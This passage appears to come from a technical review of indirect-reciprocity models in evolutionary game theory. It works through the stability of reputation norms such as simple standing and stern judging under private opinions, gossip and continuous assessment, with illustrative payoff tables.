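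H = g × [h × R(G,help) + (1 − h) × R(B,help)] + (1 − g) × [h × R(G,refuse) + (1 − h) × R(B,refuse)]

The letter G or B is now Charlie's own opinion of the recipient. Residents help those they think well of, so H is also how often they help the mutant. The formula is a straight line in g. Its slope is

a = h × D(G) + (1 − h) × D(B)

where D(G) is the amount by which helping instead of refusing raises the chance of a good verdict when the observer likes the recipient, and D(B) is the same difference when the observer does not.

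The mutant's payoff, bH − cg, is also linear in g, with slope ab − c. The mutant therefore does best by always helping if ab > c and by never helping if ab < c. Residents lie on the same line, between these two extremes, so either ALLC or ALLD earns more than they do unless ab = c. When ab = c, every mutant earns the same as the residents, as under Generous Scoring. Therefore, no norm that makes help conditional on reputation can be strictly stable.

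With b = 3, c = 1 and 2% of verdicts reversed, the formulas give these results for the four familiar assessment rules:

| Residents' rule | Share of good opinions | How often residents help a mutant | Residents' payoff | Best mutant | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 0.875 | 0.14 + 0.84g | 1.75 | ALLC | 1.94 |
| Image scoring | 0.50 | 0.02 + 0.96g | 1.00 | ALLC | 1.94 |
| Stern judging | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | ALLD | 1.50 |
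| Shunning | 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.02g | 0.04 | ALLD | 0.06 |

Under stern judging, a mutant's conduct has no effect on how often it receives help. Half the observers think the recipient is good and approve of helping, while the other half think the recipient is bad and disapprove, so the two effects cancel.

Murase and Hilbe tested the predicted straight line by simulating 99 residents and one mutant under each of these four rules. Some mutants helped at random with a fixed probability, and others followed a second-order norm of their own. All of them fell on the line, regardless of how they arrived at their frequency of helping.

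The intuition is that Alice, as donor, cares what Charlie will think of her. It would be useful to help Bob only when Charlie likes Bob, but Alice doesn't know whether he does and can't infer it from her own opinion of Bob. If she helps only people she likes, she looks to Charlie as if she helps at random. She should then help everyone if helping leaves her better off on average, and no one otherwise.

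The same point produces a mutant that residents can never remove. Among followers of simple standing, a person who helps at random 87.5% of the time receives as much help as a resident and bears the same costs. Murase and Hilbe found that their payoffs stay equal however common the random helpers become. They also extended the proof to any number of reputation labels and simulated two three-label norms that are stable under public assessment. The relation was again a straight line for both norms.

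Cooperation can still survive in a mixture of strategies. ALLC invades simple standing when rare but loses its advantage as it spreads, because fewer people remain who reward a good reputation. With b = 3 and 2% errors, the two strategies balance at about 64% ALLC and 36% simple standing. Everyone then earns 1.98, just above the 1.97 that a rare ALLD mutant would earn. Earlier studies also found that such mixtures can resist ALLD, but Murase and Hilbe leave open whether the mixtures can resist a wider range of mutants.

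### Vera among followers of simple standing

If everyone on the street again follows simple standing, with b = 3, c = 1 and 2% errors, then under public assessment 98% of people would have a good reputation, and Vera and her neighbours would each earn 1.96.

With independent opinions, only 87.5% of the residents' opinions of each other are good. An observer who follows simple standing condemns a donor for refusing to help someone the observer likes. In 0.875 × 0.125, or about 11%, of encounters, the observer likes the recipient but the donor does not, so the observer condemns a refusal that the donor thinks is justified. Residents help each other 87.5% of the time and earn 2 × 0.875 = 1.75.

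Vera has the same action rule, so she helps those she approves of and refuses the rest. She means to approve of everyone but errs 2% of the time, as other observers do, so she helps 98% of the time. Her neighbours help her with frequency 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.98 = 0.963. She earns 3 × 0.963 − 0.98, or about 1.91, and invades.

The straight line also gives the payoffs of other discriminators who judge by a different rule. Tom, the image scorer, approves of whoever helped. Since residents help 87.5% of the time, he thinks well of 86% of them after errors. The results for two benefits are:

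| Assessment rule | How often this person helps | How often residents help this person | Payoff if b = 3 | Payoff if b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing (resident) | 87.5% | 87.5% | 1.75 | 0.088 |
| Approve of everyone (Vera) | 98% | 96% | 1.91 | 0.080 |
| Image scoring (Tom) | 86% | 86% | 1.73 | 0.089 |
| Stern judging | 50% | 56% | 1.18 | 0.116 |
| Shunning | 12.5% | 24.5% | 0.61 | 0.145 |

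The order reverses because helping is worth its cost only if b/c exceeds 1/0.84, or about 1.19. Any mutant that judges more kindly than the residents can invade above this threshold, and any that judges more harshly can invade below it. All these mutants were neutral when reputations were public.

In this model, leaving out mutants that differ only in how they judge others happens not to change which norms pass the test. Such a mutant can do no better than ALLC or ALLD, and a test against other action rules already includes both. But the reason for leaving these mutants out is wrong, because they do not earn the same payoff as the residents, even though they have no influence on anyone's opinions.

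### When opinions are correlated

People who see the same events or talk to each other will agree more often than chance would make them. Murase and Hilbe measure this by h_G, the probability that Alice thinks well of Bob, given that Charlie does. A companion quantity, h_B, is the probability that Alice thinks well of Bob, given that Charlie thinks badly of him. The two are linked, because the share of pairs in which only Charlie likes Bob must equal the share in which only Alice does:

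h × (1 − h_G) = (1 − h) × h_B

Alice's own opinion is now a clue to Charlie's. If she likes Bob, Charlie likes him too with probability h_G. If she doesn't, Charlie likes him with probability h_B, which is lower. As under public assessment, a good opinion is worth b if the norm is second-order and donors are discriminators. Discriminating is therefore Alice's best choice if both of these conditions hold:

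- When she likes Bob, helping pays: b × [h_G × D(G) + (1 − h_G) × D(B)] > c
- When she dislikes Bob, helping does not pay: b × [h_B × D(G) + (1 − h_B) × D(B)] < c

Murase and Hilbe state equivalent conditions in terms of h and h_G. If opinions are independent, h_G and h_B both equal h, so the two left sides are equal. One cannot then be above c and the other below it, which gives the earlier impossibility result. If opinions are public, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0, and the conditions reduce to bD(G) > c and bD(B) < c, as in the public model.

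The two conditions are weaker evidence of stability than the result for independent opinions was of instability, because Murase and Hilbe derived them for a mutant with a different action rule but the residents' assessment rule. Her opinions agree with Charlie's as often as any resident's do, so h_G also applies to her. The conditions do not cover a mutant who judges by another rule, because her opinions may agree with Charlie's more or less often than the residents' do.

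### When everyone watches

Suppose everybody sees every act, but each person judges it separately and makes separate mistakes. With 2% errors and simple standing, h is about 0.96 and h_G about 0.98, so people nearly always agree about whom they like. They agree much less about whom they dislike. By the formula above, h_B is about 0.52, so if Alice thinks badly of Bob, there is a slightly better than even chance that Charlie thinks well of him.

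When errors are rare, bad opinions come in roughly equal numbers from two sources. Some are isolated errors, as when Alice alone misjudges Bob. The rest follow from such errors. When Alice then refuses to help Bob, nearly everyone else condemns her because they still think well of him. So about half of all bad opinions are shared by no one else, and the other half are shared by almost everyone.

This sets an upper limit on the benefit. Simple standing approves of anything done to a disliked recipient, so D(B) is 0, and D(G) is 0.96. When Alice dislikes Bob, refusing him saves her c but loses her a good opinion, worth b, about half the time, so refusing is worthwhile only if b/2 is less than c. As errors become very rare, simple standing is stable against other action rules when b/c is between 1 and 2. With 2% errors, the range is about 1.06 to 2.01. Murase and Hilbe note that this agrees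 with earlier work by Fujimoto and Ohtsuki on private assessment. The invasion analysis in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) is narrower still, with ALLC and ALLD as the only mutants.

At b = 3, ALLC therefore invades, earning 1.94 against the residents' 1.92. Vera would now earn 1.90 and fail to invade. Her 2% of mistaken refusals fall mostly on people everyone else likes, whereas ALLC never refuses anyone. So when opinions are correlated, a mutant who approves of everyone is no longer a slightly weaker version of one who helps everyone.

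Stern judging does worse. Opinions remain as good as random even though everybody sees everything, because a disagreement about the recipient always becomes a disagreement about the donor. Both h and h_G settle at one half. Since D(G) is 0.96 and D(B) is −0.96, the condition for helping a liked recipient becomes

0.96 × (2h_G − 1) × b > c

With h_G at one half, the left side is zero at any benefit, so ALLD always invades. Stern judging could be stable if something else raised agreement. At b = 3, h_G would have to exceed about 0.67. The supplement misprints D(G) and D(B) as having the same sign for stern judging, but its threshold for b/c is correct.

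Murase and Hilbe also simulated rules between these two, under which observers approve of helping a disliked recipient with some probability. When that probability is around one half, about 90% of opinions are good, and discriminators are stable over a wide range of benefits. Such observers are lenient enough to limit disagreement but still give donors a reason not to help everyone. The range narrows if fewer people see each act and vanishes as the model approaches solitary observation.

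### Agreement through gossip

Researchers usually justify assuming that everyone shares one opinion by appealing to gossip. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, asked how much gossip that assumption requires. In their model, each person first privately judges every donor on one randomly chosen act, as under solitary observation. In each round of gossip that follows, everyone asks a random peer about a given person and adopts the peer's view. People then play again using the resulting opinions.

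Copying leaves the average share of good opinions unchanged at that moment but makes people agree. Two people's views of Bob match for certain if both trace back to the same original observer. In a population of N people, the chance that two views do not share an origin after T rounds is e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. Only in that case can they disagree, so

1 − h_G = (1 − h) × e^(−τ)

Kawakatsu and colleagues let only discriminators, ALLC and ALLD compete. Murase and Hilbe put this formula into their own two conditions and recovered the same threshold for stern judging, this time against every alternative action rule. With 2% errors, the conditions give:

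| Amount of gossip (τ) | Good opinions, simple standing | Simple standing stable if b/c is | Good opinions, stern judging | Stern judging stable if b/c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | never | 50% | never |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.14 to 1.27 | 55% | above 5.61 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 1.09 to 1.50 | 66% | above 2.09 |
| 1 | 97% | 1.05 to 2.92 | 94% | above 1.09 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.04 to 21 | 98% | above 1.04 |
| Unlimited (public) | 98% | above 1.04 | 98% | above 1.04 |

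Simple standing produces a larger share of good opinions than stern judging at every level of gossip short of full agreement, but ALLC sets an upper limit on the benefit at which simple standing is stable. Stern judging has no upper limit, because an observer using it condemns anyone who helps someone the observer dislikes. With b/c = 3, stern judging is stable once τ exceeds 0.20, while simple standing needs τ above 1.03. But a stable norm can still perform poorly. At τ = 0.20, only 60% of stern judges' opinions are good, and they earn about 1.20 each.

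These amounts of gossip are larger than they look. In a street of 50, τ = 1 means everyone asks somebody about each neighbour 50 times before the next round of observations. A group twice as large needs twice as many rounds of gossip to reach the same agreement. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions may limit the size of groups that can cooperate through reputation.

### Dissenters who agree more with everyone else

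Murase and Hilbe considered only mutants who act differently, and they warn that a mutant whose way of judging increases agreement could perhaps invade. Under their conditions for a stable norm, Alice benefits from helping Bob if Charlie likes him but not if Charlie dislikes him. She therefore gains by bringing her opinions closer to Charlie's, which she might do by judging people differently.

This happens in a second form of Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, where everyone uses the same gossip source instead of asking random peers. Each person copies the source's opinion with probability Q and otherwise keeps their own judgment. Two people both copy the source with probability Q², so for the residents this form is equivalent to peer gossip with e^(−τ) = 1 − Q².

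Suppose everyone follows simple standing and consults the source half the time, with b = 1.4, c = 1 and 2% errors. By the two conditions, the norm is stable against other action rules when b/c is between 1.09 and 1.48. Vera consults the source as often as anyone, but when she relies on her own judgment she approves of nearly everybody. The payoffs work out at:

| | How often this person helps | How often residents help this person | Payoff |
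|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.375 |
| ALLC | 100% | 98.0% | 0.372 |
| ALLD | 0% | 7.9% | 0.111 |
| Vera | 95.9% | 95.7% | 0.381 |

No mutant action rule can invade here, but Vera can. She agrees with a randomly chosen resident about 93% of the time, while two residents agree with each other about 91% of the time, so she is the kind of mutant that Murase and Hilbe had in mind.

Vera's advantage comes from the opinions that people do not copy. A resident who dislikes Bob because of a private observation has learned nothing about what Charlie thinks, and Charlie probably likes Bob. Refusing Bob on that basis saves the resident 1 but loses about 1.26 in future help. Vera seldom makes this mistake, but she still refuses people whom the source condemns. ALLC helps those people too, and gains too little in return to make up for it. With these numbers, Vera invades whenever b/c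 exceeds about 1.11, which covers nearly all of the range in which simple standing passes the usual test.

In the peer-gossip form, however, Vera has no advantage. Everyone adopts a peer's view in every round, so a single round replaces all her judgments with those of residents, and she then helps the same people as often as they do. As in the public model, she ties with residents, even when opinions are far from fully shared, provided that she believes what she hears. The two forms of gossip are equivalent for residents but not for someone who judges differently.

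The problem can also arise without a gossip source. Suppose everyone watches and 10% of verdicts are wrong. Under Murase and Hilbe's conditions, simple standing is then stable against other action rules when b/c is between about 1.44 and 2.18. But in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, image scorers like Tom invade it whenever b/c is below 1.92.

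## A continuous model with mutants that judge slightly differently

Tom and Vera disagree with their neighbours about whole verdicts. Fixed yes-or-no assessment rules allow no smaller disagreement, because the smallest change to a rule turns one "good" into "bad" or the reverse. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) studies much smaller differences by letting opinions and help take any value from 0 to 1. People act on their own private opinions, so a small difference in judgment still leads to a small difference in how much they help.

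### Opinions and help on a sliding scale

Let m_ij be person i's opinion of person j, where 1 is perfectly good and 0 is perfectly bad. The image matrix here also includes each person's opinion of themselves. Two functions replace the usual tables of decisions and verdicts:

- The behaviour function β gives the amount of help. It depends on the donor's opinion of themselves and on the donor's opinion of the recipient. A donor who gives an amount β pays cβ, and the recipient gains bβ.
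- The assessment function α(x, y, z) gives the observer's new opinion of the donor. It depends on the observer's old opinion of the donor (x), the amount of help (y) and the observer's opinion of the recipient (z).

Lee and colleagues make a yes-or-no norm continuous by interpolating between its verdicts. Donors give help equal to their opinion of the recipient. Under simple standing, an observer then rates the donor at α = 1 − z(1 − y), where y is the help given and z is the observer's rating of the recipient. The donor's rating falls below 1 by the help withheld times the recipient's rating. For example, a donor who gives 0.6 to someone the observer rates at 0.5 gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

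Each observer sees a given act with probability q. In the long run, each opinion equals the average of α over all the recipients a donor meets, and q affects only how quickly opinions reach this average.

### From a harsher opinion to a lower payoff

Suppose the residents all follow one norm, hold the highest possible opinion of each other and help fully. Nora, a mutant, has the same behaviour function, but she moves every verdict 2% of the way towards its opposite, which on average is the same as reversing one verdict in fifty. Since everyone around her deserves the highest possible opinion, hers can only be too low.

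The residents are identical, so the matrix reduces to four numbers: what residents think of each other, what they think of Nora, what she thinks of them and what she thinks of herself. In a very large population, one mutant has a negligible effect on the first number, which stays at 1. The problem then has only two players, Nora and a typical resident.

Lee and colleagues write the mutant's functions as α − δ and β − η, where δ and η are small, and ignore squares and products of small terms. The answer then depends on five slopes, which measure how strongly α and β respond to small departures from full cooperation:

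| Slope | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A_x | how much a lower old opinion of the donor lowers the new one |
| A_y | how much withholding help from a good recipient lowers the observer's opinion |
| A_z | how much a less good recipient lowers the observer's opinion of a donor who helped fully |
| B_x | how much less donors help when they think less of themselves |
| B_y | how much less donors help when they think less of the recipient |

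Let δ₁ be the amount by which Nora marks down a good person who fully helps another good person, so δ₁ is 0.02. Her judgment affects her payoff in four steps:

1. She marks residents down by δ₁. If A_x or A_z is above zero, her lower opinions of the donor and recipient reduce her next verdict further. Her opinion of residents settles at 1 − δ₁/(1 − A_x − A_z).
2. She helps them less. Let d be the help she withholds. If B_x is zero, d = B_y × δ₁/(1 − A_x − A_z).
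3. Residents see her withhold help from good people, and their opinion of her settles at 1 − A_y × d/(1 − A_x).
4. They withhold help from her in turn, by B_y times the amount their opinion has fallen.

Nora saves cd and loses b × A_y × B_y × d/(1 − A_x). She does worse than the residents if

b/c > (1 − A_x)/(A_y B_y)

The required benefit is high if observers barely react to withheld help (low A_y) or if donors barely react to a poor reputation (low B_y). It is lower if old opinions strongly affect new ones (high A_x), because each lapse then also lowers later verdicts. The other two slopes, A_z and B_x, affect the size of Nora's gain or loss but not its sign.

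Under simple standing, A_y and B_y are 1 and the other slopes are 0. (One figure caption gives the first three slopes as 1, 0 and 1, a misprint for 0, 1 and 0.) Lee and colleagues also use a less responsive variant in which A_y and B_y are 0.9. With b = 2 and c = 1, the steps give:

| | Simple standing | Less responsive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's opinion of a resident | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Her help to a resident | 0.98 | 0.982 |
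| A resident's opinion of her | 0.98 | 0.984 |
| A resident's help to her | 0.98 | 0.985 |
| Her payoff (residents earn 1) | 0.98 | 0.989 |
| She loses if b/c exceeds | 1 | 1.23 |

If b is only 1.1, Nora has the advantage under the less responsive variant. She earns 0.102 and the residents earn 0.100.

Lee and colleagues checked the threshold by simulating 50 people, half of them mutants like Nora. The threshold matched the prediction when observers saw acts correctly. It was higher when observers sometimes misperceived acts, and in that case it rose further when they observed fewer acts. In a separate simulation of simple standing, with both misperceptions and failed actions, the mutants still earned less than the residents, but the gap was smaller than the predicted 0.02. Observers saw only 40% of acts in that simulation, which is below the c/b of one half that Nowak and Sigmund's 1998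 condition requires.

### The same condition for judging and acting

In this model, the same inequality applies to Nora and to a mutant who acts differently. If someone judges as the residents do but gives 0.02 less help, only the first two steps change, because residents respond to the help they see withheld, whatever the reason. With the less responsive variant and b = 2, this person loses 0.0124. Nora loses slightly less, 0.0112, because she converts only 90% of her harsher opinion into withheld help.

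The inequality is also a special case of the result for independent opinions. The slope a of Murase and Hilbe's straight line is the extra help a person receives for each extra unit of help given. Here a = A_y B_y/(1 − A_x), and the condition is again ab > c.

When players share averaged opinions, as in the model of Mun and colleagues, mutants that judge slightly differently do as well as the residents, but a rare mutant that acts slightly differently still faces the same threshold.

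To this order of approximation, the payoff gap does not depend on how many mutants there are. With the less responsive variant, if half the population judges like Nora, residents rate each other at about 0.965 and the mutants at about 0.949. Everyone is worse off than under full cooperation, but the gap between the two ratings is 0.016, the same as for a lone mutant. Mutants with a small deviation that earn more than residents when rare would therefore keep earning more until they took over. This is not true of large differences. In a mixture of L1 and L8, Lee and colleagues found that followers of L1 earn more only when they are the majority.

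### When a small disagreement does not stay small

The four steps assume that Nora's opinions settle close to the residents'. This requires A_x + A_z < 1, which holds for only four of the leading eight. The other four, L2, L5, L6 and L8, assign a bad reputation to a good donor who helps a bad recipient, so A_z is 1.

Among stern judges (L6), for example, Nora rates one resident at 0.98 and then sees another resident help that person fully. Under stern judging, helping someone slightly bad is itself slightly bad, so she lowers her opinion of the helper too, and then of whoever helps the helper. If the residents still think perfectly well of each other, her opinion of them in the model is one half. With b = 2 and c = 1, she earns 0.5 instead of 1, whereas under simple standing the same 2% difference in judgment lowers her payoff by 2%.

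But a population of stern judges would not stay at full cooperation either. Small disagreements among residents grow in the same way under all four norms. Mun and colleagues found that even when everyone follows the norm, average opinions settle at about 0.65 under L2, 0.62 under L5, 0.5 under stern judging and 0 under L8, so the inequality is not evidence that these norms are stable.

### Mutants who judge more kindly

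A more serious limit is that the analysis starts from full cooperation. Residents already approve of everyone, and nobody can have an opinion above 1 or give more than full help, so the analysis covers only mutants who are less generous than the residents.

This explains why image scoring, like simple standing, passes the test whenever b exceeds c, even though ALLC easily invades image scoring in the yes-or-no models. The two rules have the same five slopes because they differ only in how they judge refusing to help a bad recipient. Near full cooperation, the recipient is only slightly bad and help is only slightly reduced, and the calculation ignores the product of these two small departures.

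Some mutants agree with the residents about full help between good people but disagree about everything else. For these mutants δ₁ is zero, so the calculation gives no definite answer. Lee and colleagues simulated such mutants, with randomly chosen rules, as 10% of a population in which everyone else used simple standing. The mutants' payoffs correlated strongly with how quickly small disagreements would grow if everyone used the mutant's norm.

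### Keeping the second-order terms

The same group restored the missing products in *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2022). They acknowledged that the earlier approximation had given "an inconclusive or incorrect answer" for image scoring, and examined how a population recovers from mistakes when everyone follows the same norm.

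Let ε be the average amount by which opinions fall short of 1. Under simple standing, ε shrinks at a rate of ε² per observed act, so recovery slows as ε falls. It takes about 10 observations of each donor for ε to fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and another 20 for it to halve again. L1 recovers twice as fast because its bad donors help each other. Under image scoring, opinions have no tendency to recover.

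If mistakes keep happening at a small rate ζ, ε settles at about √ζ under simple standing, so one mistake in 10,000 lowers opinions by about 1%. Sigmund's rough calculation for yes-or-no opinions gives the same square root.

Mun and Baek (2023), in *Second-order effects of mutation in continuous indirect reciprocity*, applied the second-order method to mutants. They simulated one slightly harsh judge among 49 residents, whose norm was image scoring, simple standing or a blend of the two. The mutant earned less than the residents in nearly every donation game, with a threshold close to b/c = 1 for all the blends. What changed was the damage to everyone's opinions, which was smaller the closer the norm was to simple standing. In their exact solution for image scoring, a lasting minority of such judges eventually drags every opinion in the population down to 0. (Their simulations avoid this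 by making the residents slightly forgiving.)

Their approximation matched the simulations for L1, simple standing, L4, L7 and image scoring. It failed for the same four norms as before.

### When carelessness pays

*Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) drops the assumption of small deviations. Everyone shares the same norm, but residents reverse their verdicts at one rate and a rare mutant at another. The mutant is therefore a mild assessment-only mutant that is more or less careful than the residents.

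Under simple standing, a more careless judge has a lower opinion of others and helps them less. Whether this pays depends on how often the residents themselves make mistakes. With b = 2 and c = 1, the equations give these payoffs for a mutant who judges by tossing a coin:

| Residents' error rate | Residents' payoff | Coin-tosser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

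Above an error rate of about 15%, residents are too inaccurate to punish stinginess effectively, so careless judges invade. Each invasion makes the population less accurate, and Le and Baek conclude that repeated invasions would destroy the norm. If b/c is 3, the threshold rises to about 24%. Simulations with yes-or-no opinions matched the calculation for b/c = 2.

For simple standing, these equations are the same as Murase and Hilbe's for independent opinions, and the threshold is the error rate at which ab = c. Below the threshold, a judge who is more careful than the residents earns more than they do, so selection favours accuracy. But selection still favours Vera too, so low error rates keep out careless judges without keeping out kinder ones.

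The other familiar rules have no such threshold. Under image scoring and stern judging, average opinions are one half whatever the error rates, so careless and careful judges do equally well. Under shunning, careless judges always do worse, because careful shunners condemn nearly everybody, while a judge who makes more mistakes approves of more people and so helps more often.

L8 is similarly harsh. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, gave everyone in a population a different error rate and found that L8 punishes error-prone judges more heavily than any other leading-eight norm does. They suggest that this punishment could protect the norm from errors, although L8 sustains very little cooperation when opinions are private.

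The continuous model can also be wrong about the yes-or-no model it approximates. For L7, it predicts that average opinions fall to one half at any error rate. In simulations with yes-or-no opinions, nearly everyone keeps a good reputation as long as errors are rare. The continuous equations multiply average opinions, as if two people's views of the same recipient were independent. Under L7, this makes the terms that could restore good opinions cancel exactly. When observers tend to agree about the recipient, those terms do not cancel, and good reputations can recover.

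## Large comparisons in which mutants may judge by any rule

Tom can invade simple standing at benefits where no mutant action rule can, but this result covers only one mutant and one norm. Several studies have compared whole families of norms and let mutants judge by any rule in the family. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) compared the 4,096 norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had searched. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021) compared 258 strategies, and *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki) compared 16. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) let 2,080 norms compete in simulated evolution.

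Opinions are private in all four studies, but other assumptions differ:

| Study | Rivals of a discriminating norm | Who sees each act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta | all 4,095 others | everyone | intended help fails |
| Perret and colleagues | 255 with another assessment rule, ALLC and ALLD | a few people | donors do the opposite of what they intend, observers reverse verdicts |
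| Fujimoto and Ohtsuki | 15, all with another assessment rule | everyone | observers reverse verdicts |
| Murase and Hilbe | all 2,079 others | everyone | observers reverse verdicts |

### When observers never misjudge

Testing every pair of 4,096 norms takes more than 15 million comparisons, so Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta worked in two steps. They first repeated Ohtsuki and Iwasa's test, in which all rivals share the residents' assessment rule. With b/c = 2 and 1% of intended help failing, 19 norms passed, counting two norms as one if they differ only by swapping the labels "good" and "bad". These included the leading eight, which earned the most, about 99% of the highest possible payoff. The other 11 earned between 25% and 91% of it.

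The second step allowed mutants to use any other assessment rule. Every norm that had passed the first step also passed the second, and this held at the other benefits and error rates tested. In this model, therefore, the first step alone gives the correct list of norms.

Although residents form their opinions privately, they always agree because they all use the same assessment rule, see every act and never misjudge it. Only a mutant can hold a different opinion. A mutant therefore faces the same shared reputations as in Glynatsi and colleagues' public model, where a stable norm prescribes the best action in each of the four situations. A mutant who judges differently will sometimes choose a different action, but that action is never better.

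Letting mutants judge by their own rules does change what they earn. Suppose Tom lives among stern judges, with b = 3, c = 1 and 1% of intended help failing. About 1% of his neighbours have just refused to help a bad recipient, as stern judging requires. Everyone else thinks well of them, but Tom disapproves and refuses to help them. He saves 0.010 and loses help worth 0.029, so he earns 1.941 while the residents earn 1.960. If he acted on the public reputations, he would earn the same as they do.

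Some mutants that differ only in assessment still tie. L3, L4, L5 and L6 differ only in how they judge someone who helps a bad recipient. Their followers never intend to give such help, and in this model an intended refusal never turns into help, so the difference never matters. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's definition of stability would disqualify all four because of this complete tie. Their list includes all four, so Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta must have counted ties as successful resistance.

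One difference from Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search is that ALLD is no longer stable. The new mutants are not responsible, because ALLD already fails against mutants that share its assessment rule. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta attribute the change to the absence of judging errors.

They also checked what happens if mutants start out with a few mistaken opinions. For about 850 norms, none of them on the stable list, these mistakes persisted and gave the mutants a higher payoff than the residents.

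### When few people see each act

Perret and colleagues assume that only a few people in a very large population, rather than everyone, see any given act, and that each observer forms a private opinion of the donor. As in solitary observation, different people's opinions of a recipient are then independent.

In Perret and colleagues' model, observers can consider the donor's old reputation as well as the recipient's, but donors look only at the recipient's. Merging norms that differ only in their labels leaves 256 discriminating strategies, plus ALLC and ALLD. They compared each strategy with all the others and counted a tie as a failed invasion.

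Without errors, the outcome can depend on the opinions people start with. Perret and colleagues therefore tried initial shares of good opinions of 10%, 50% and 90%. Fifteen cooperative strategies and 38 defecting ones were stable from all three starting points. All 15 approve of a good donor who helps, whoever the recipient is. They fall into three groups according to how they judge someone who refuses a good recipient:

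| Number of strategies | Good donor who refuses | Bad donor who refuses | Share of residents who think well of ALLD | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | bad | bad | none | b > c |
| 7 | bad | good | half | b is at least 2c |
| 4 | good | bad | the initial share | b/c exceeds 1/(1 − initial share) |

ALLD determines the b/c threshold in all three groups. In the second group, a defector regains a good reputation without helping anyone. The secondary sixteen have the same threshold for a similar reason. In the third group, a defector's reputation stays roughly where it started, so b/c must exceed 10 if 90% of initial opinions are good.

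The first group contains the assessment rules of L1, L3 and L4, but not that of L7, which also approves of good donors whoever they help. As in the continuous model, the terms that could restore good opinions under L7 cancel, so without errors the share of good opinions stays at its starting value.

### Why mistakes leave only ALLD

Once acts and verdicts could contain errors, all 15 cooperative strategies became unstable, and so did every defecting strategy except ALLD. Perret and colleagues explain that errors create disagreement, which makes discriminators help each other less. Residents can then help a lenient mutant more often than they help each other.

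In the error-free case, the cooperative strategies survive partly because Perret and colleagues count a tie in payoff as a failure to invade. When every resident has a good reputation, ALLC helps exactly as often as the residents do and receives as much in return, so it earns the same payoff. Under the strict definition of an ESS, this tie would disqualify all 15 strategies.

Even a very small error rate breaks the tie. Suppose everyone follows simple standing, b = 3, c = 1 and observers reverse one verdict in 10,000. The share of bad opinions is roughly the square root of the error rate, so it settles near 1%, a hundred times the rate of mistakes. Residents earn 1.980, and ALLC earns almost exactly 2.

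No other discriminating strategy survives either, because a mutant's reputation depends only on how often it helps. Murase and Hilbe gave this reason for second-order norms with independent opinions. If observers also consider the donor's old reputation, the relation between helping and being helped can be curved instead of straight, but the mutant still chooses only how often to help.

Residents can resist every mutant only if their own frequency of helping is the best one. Without errors, cooperative residents always help, which can be best over a wide range of benefits. Errors make them refuse some of the time, and an intermediate frequency can be best at only one exact value of b/c. ALLD avoids this problem because it never helps, whatever anyone's reputation.

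For simple standing, therefore, the errors alone change the verdict, and testing ALLC and ALLD would have been enough to find it. This is not true of every third-order rule. Suppose that discriminators judge by L1's assessment rule, with 2% of verdicts reversed, b = 1.1 and c = 1. The payoffs work out at:

| Player | How often this player helps | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 86.7% | 0.0867 |
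| ALLC | 100% | 0.078 |
| ALLD | 0% | 0.025 |
| Tom (image scoring) | 85.2% | 0.0874 |

Neither ALLC nor ALLD can invade, but Tom can. Under L1, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so constant refusal ruins a reputation, while refusing slightly more often than the residents does little harm. With these errors, neither ALLC nor ALLD can invade the rule when b/c is between 1.03 and 1.18, but mutants with other assessment rules can invade at nearly every point in that range.

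An unstable strategy may still be common in a finite population, where chance matters. With errors and b/c = 20, Perret and colleagues found that one of the 15 cooperative strategies had a larger payoff advantage over most mutants than ALLD did.

### When everyone watches and some verdicts are wrong

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki analyzed all 16 second-order assessment rules in a model where everyone sees each act but judges it separately. Everyone in the model is a discriminator, so every mutant is an assessment-only mutant.

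A person's "goodness" is the share of the population that thinks well of them. Under simple standing, with 10% of verdicts wrong, anyone who helps has a goodness of 0.90, whatever people think of the recipient. Anyone who refuses a recipient of goodness p has a goodness of 0.90 − 0.80p. A donor who refuses someone who has just helped therefore has a goodness of 0.18. A second person who refuses that donor has 0.76, because most people think badly of the donor, and a third who refuses the second has 0.30. The average goodness, weighted by how often each level occurs, is 0.815, which is also how often residents help each other.

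The same steps give a mutant's goodness in the residents' eyes, and so its payoff. With 10% of verdicts wrong, mutants with the most familiar rules invade at these values of b/c:

| Residents' rule | Approve of everyone (Vera) | Simple standing | Image scoring (Tom) | Stern judging | Shunning | Condemn everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of everyone | – | always | always | always | always | always |
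| Simple standing | above 4.38 | – | below 1.92 | below 1.31 | below 1.44 | below 1.42 |
| Image scoring | above 1.25 | above 1.25 | – | tie | below 1.25 | below 1.25 |
| Stern judging | never | never | tie | – | always | always |
| Shunning | above 11.44 | above 10.63 | above 6.43 | above 11.58 | – | below 5.96 |
| Condemn everyone | never | never | never | never | never | – |

Only three of the 16 rules can resist all the others at some value of b/c: simple standing, shunning, and condemning everyone. Of these, only simple standing sustains much cooperation.

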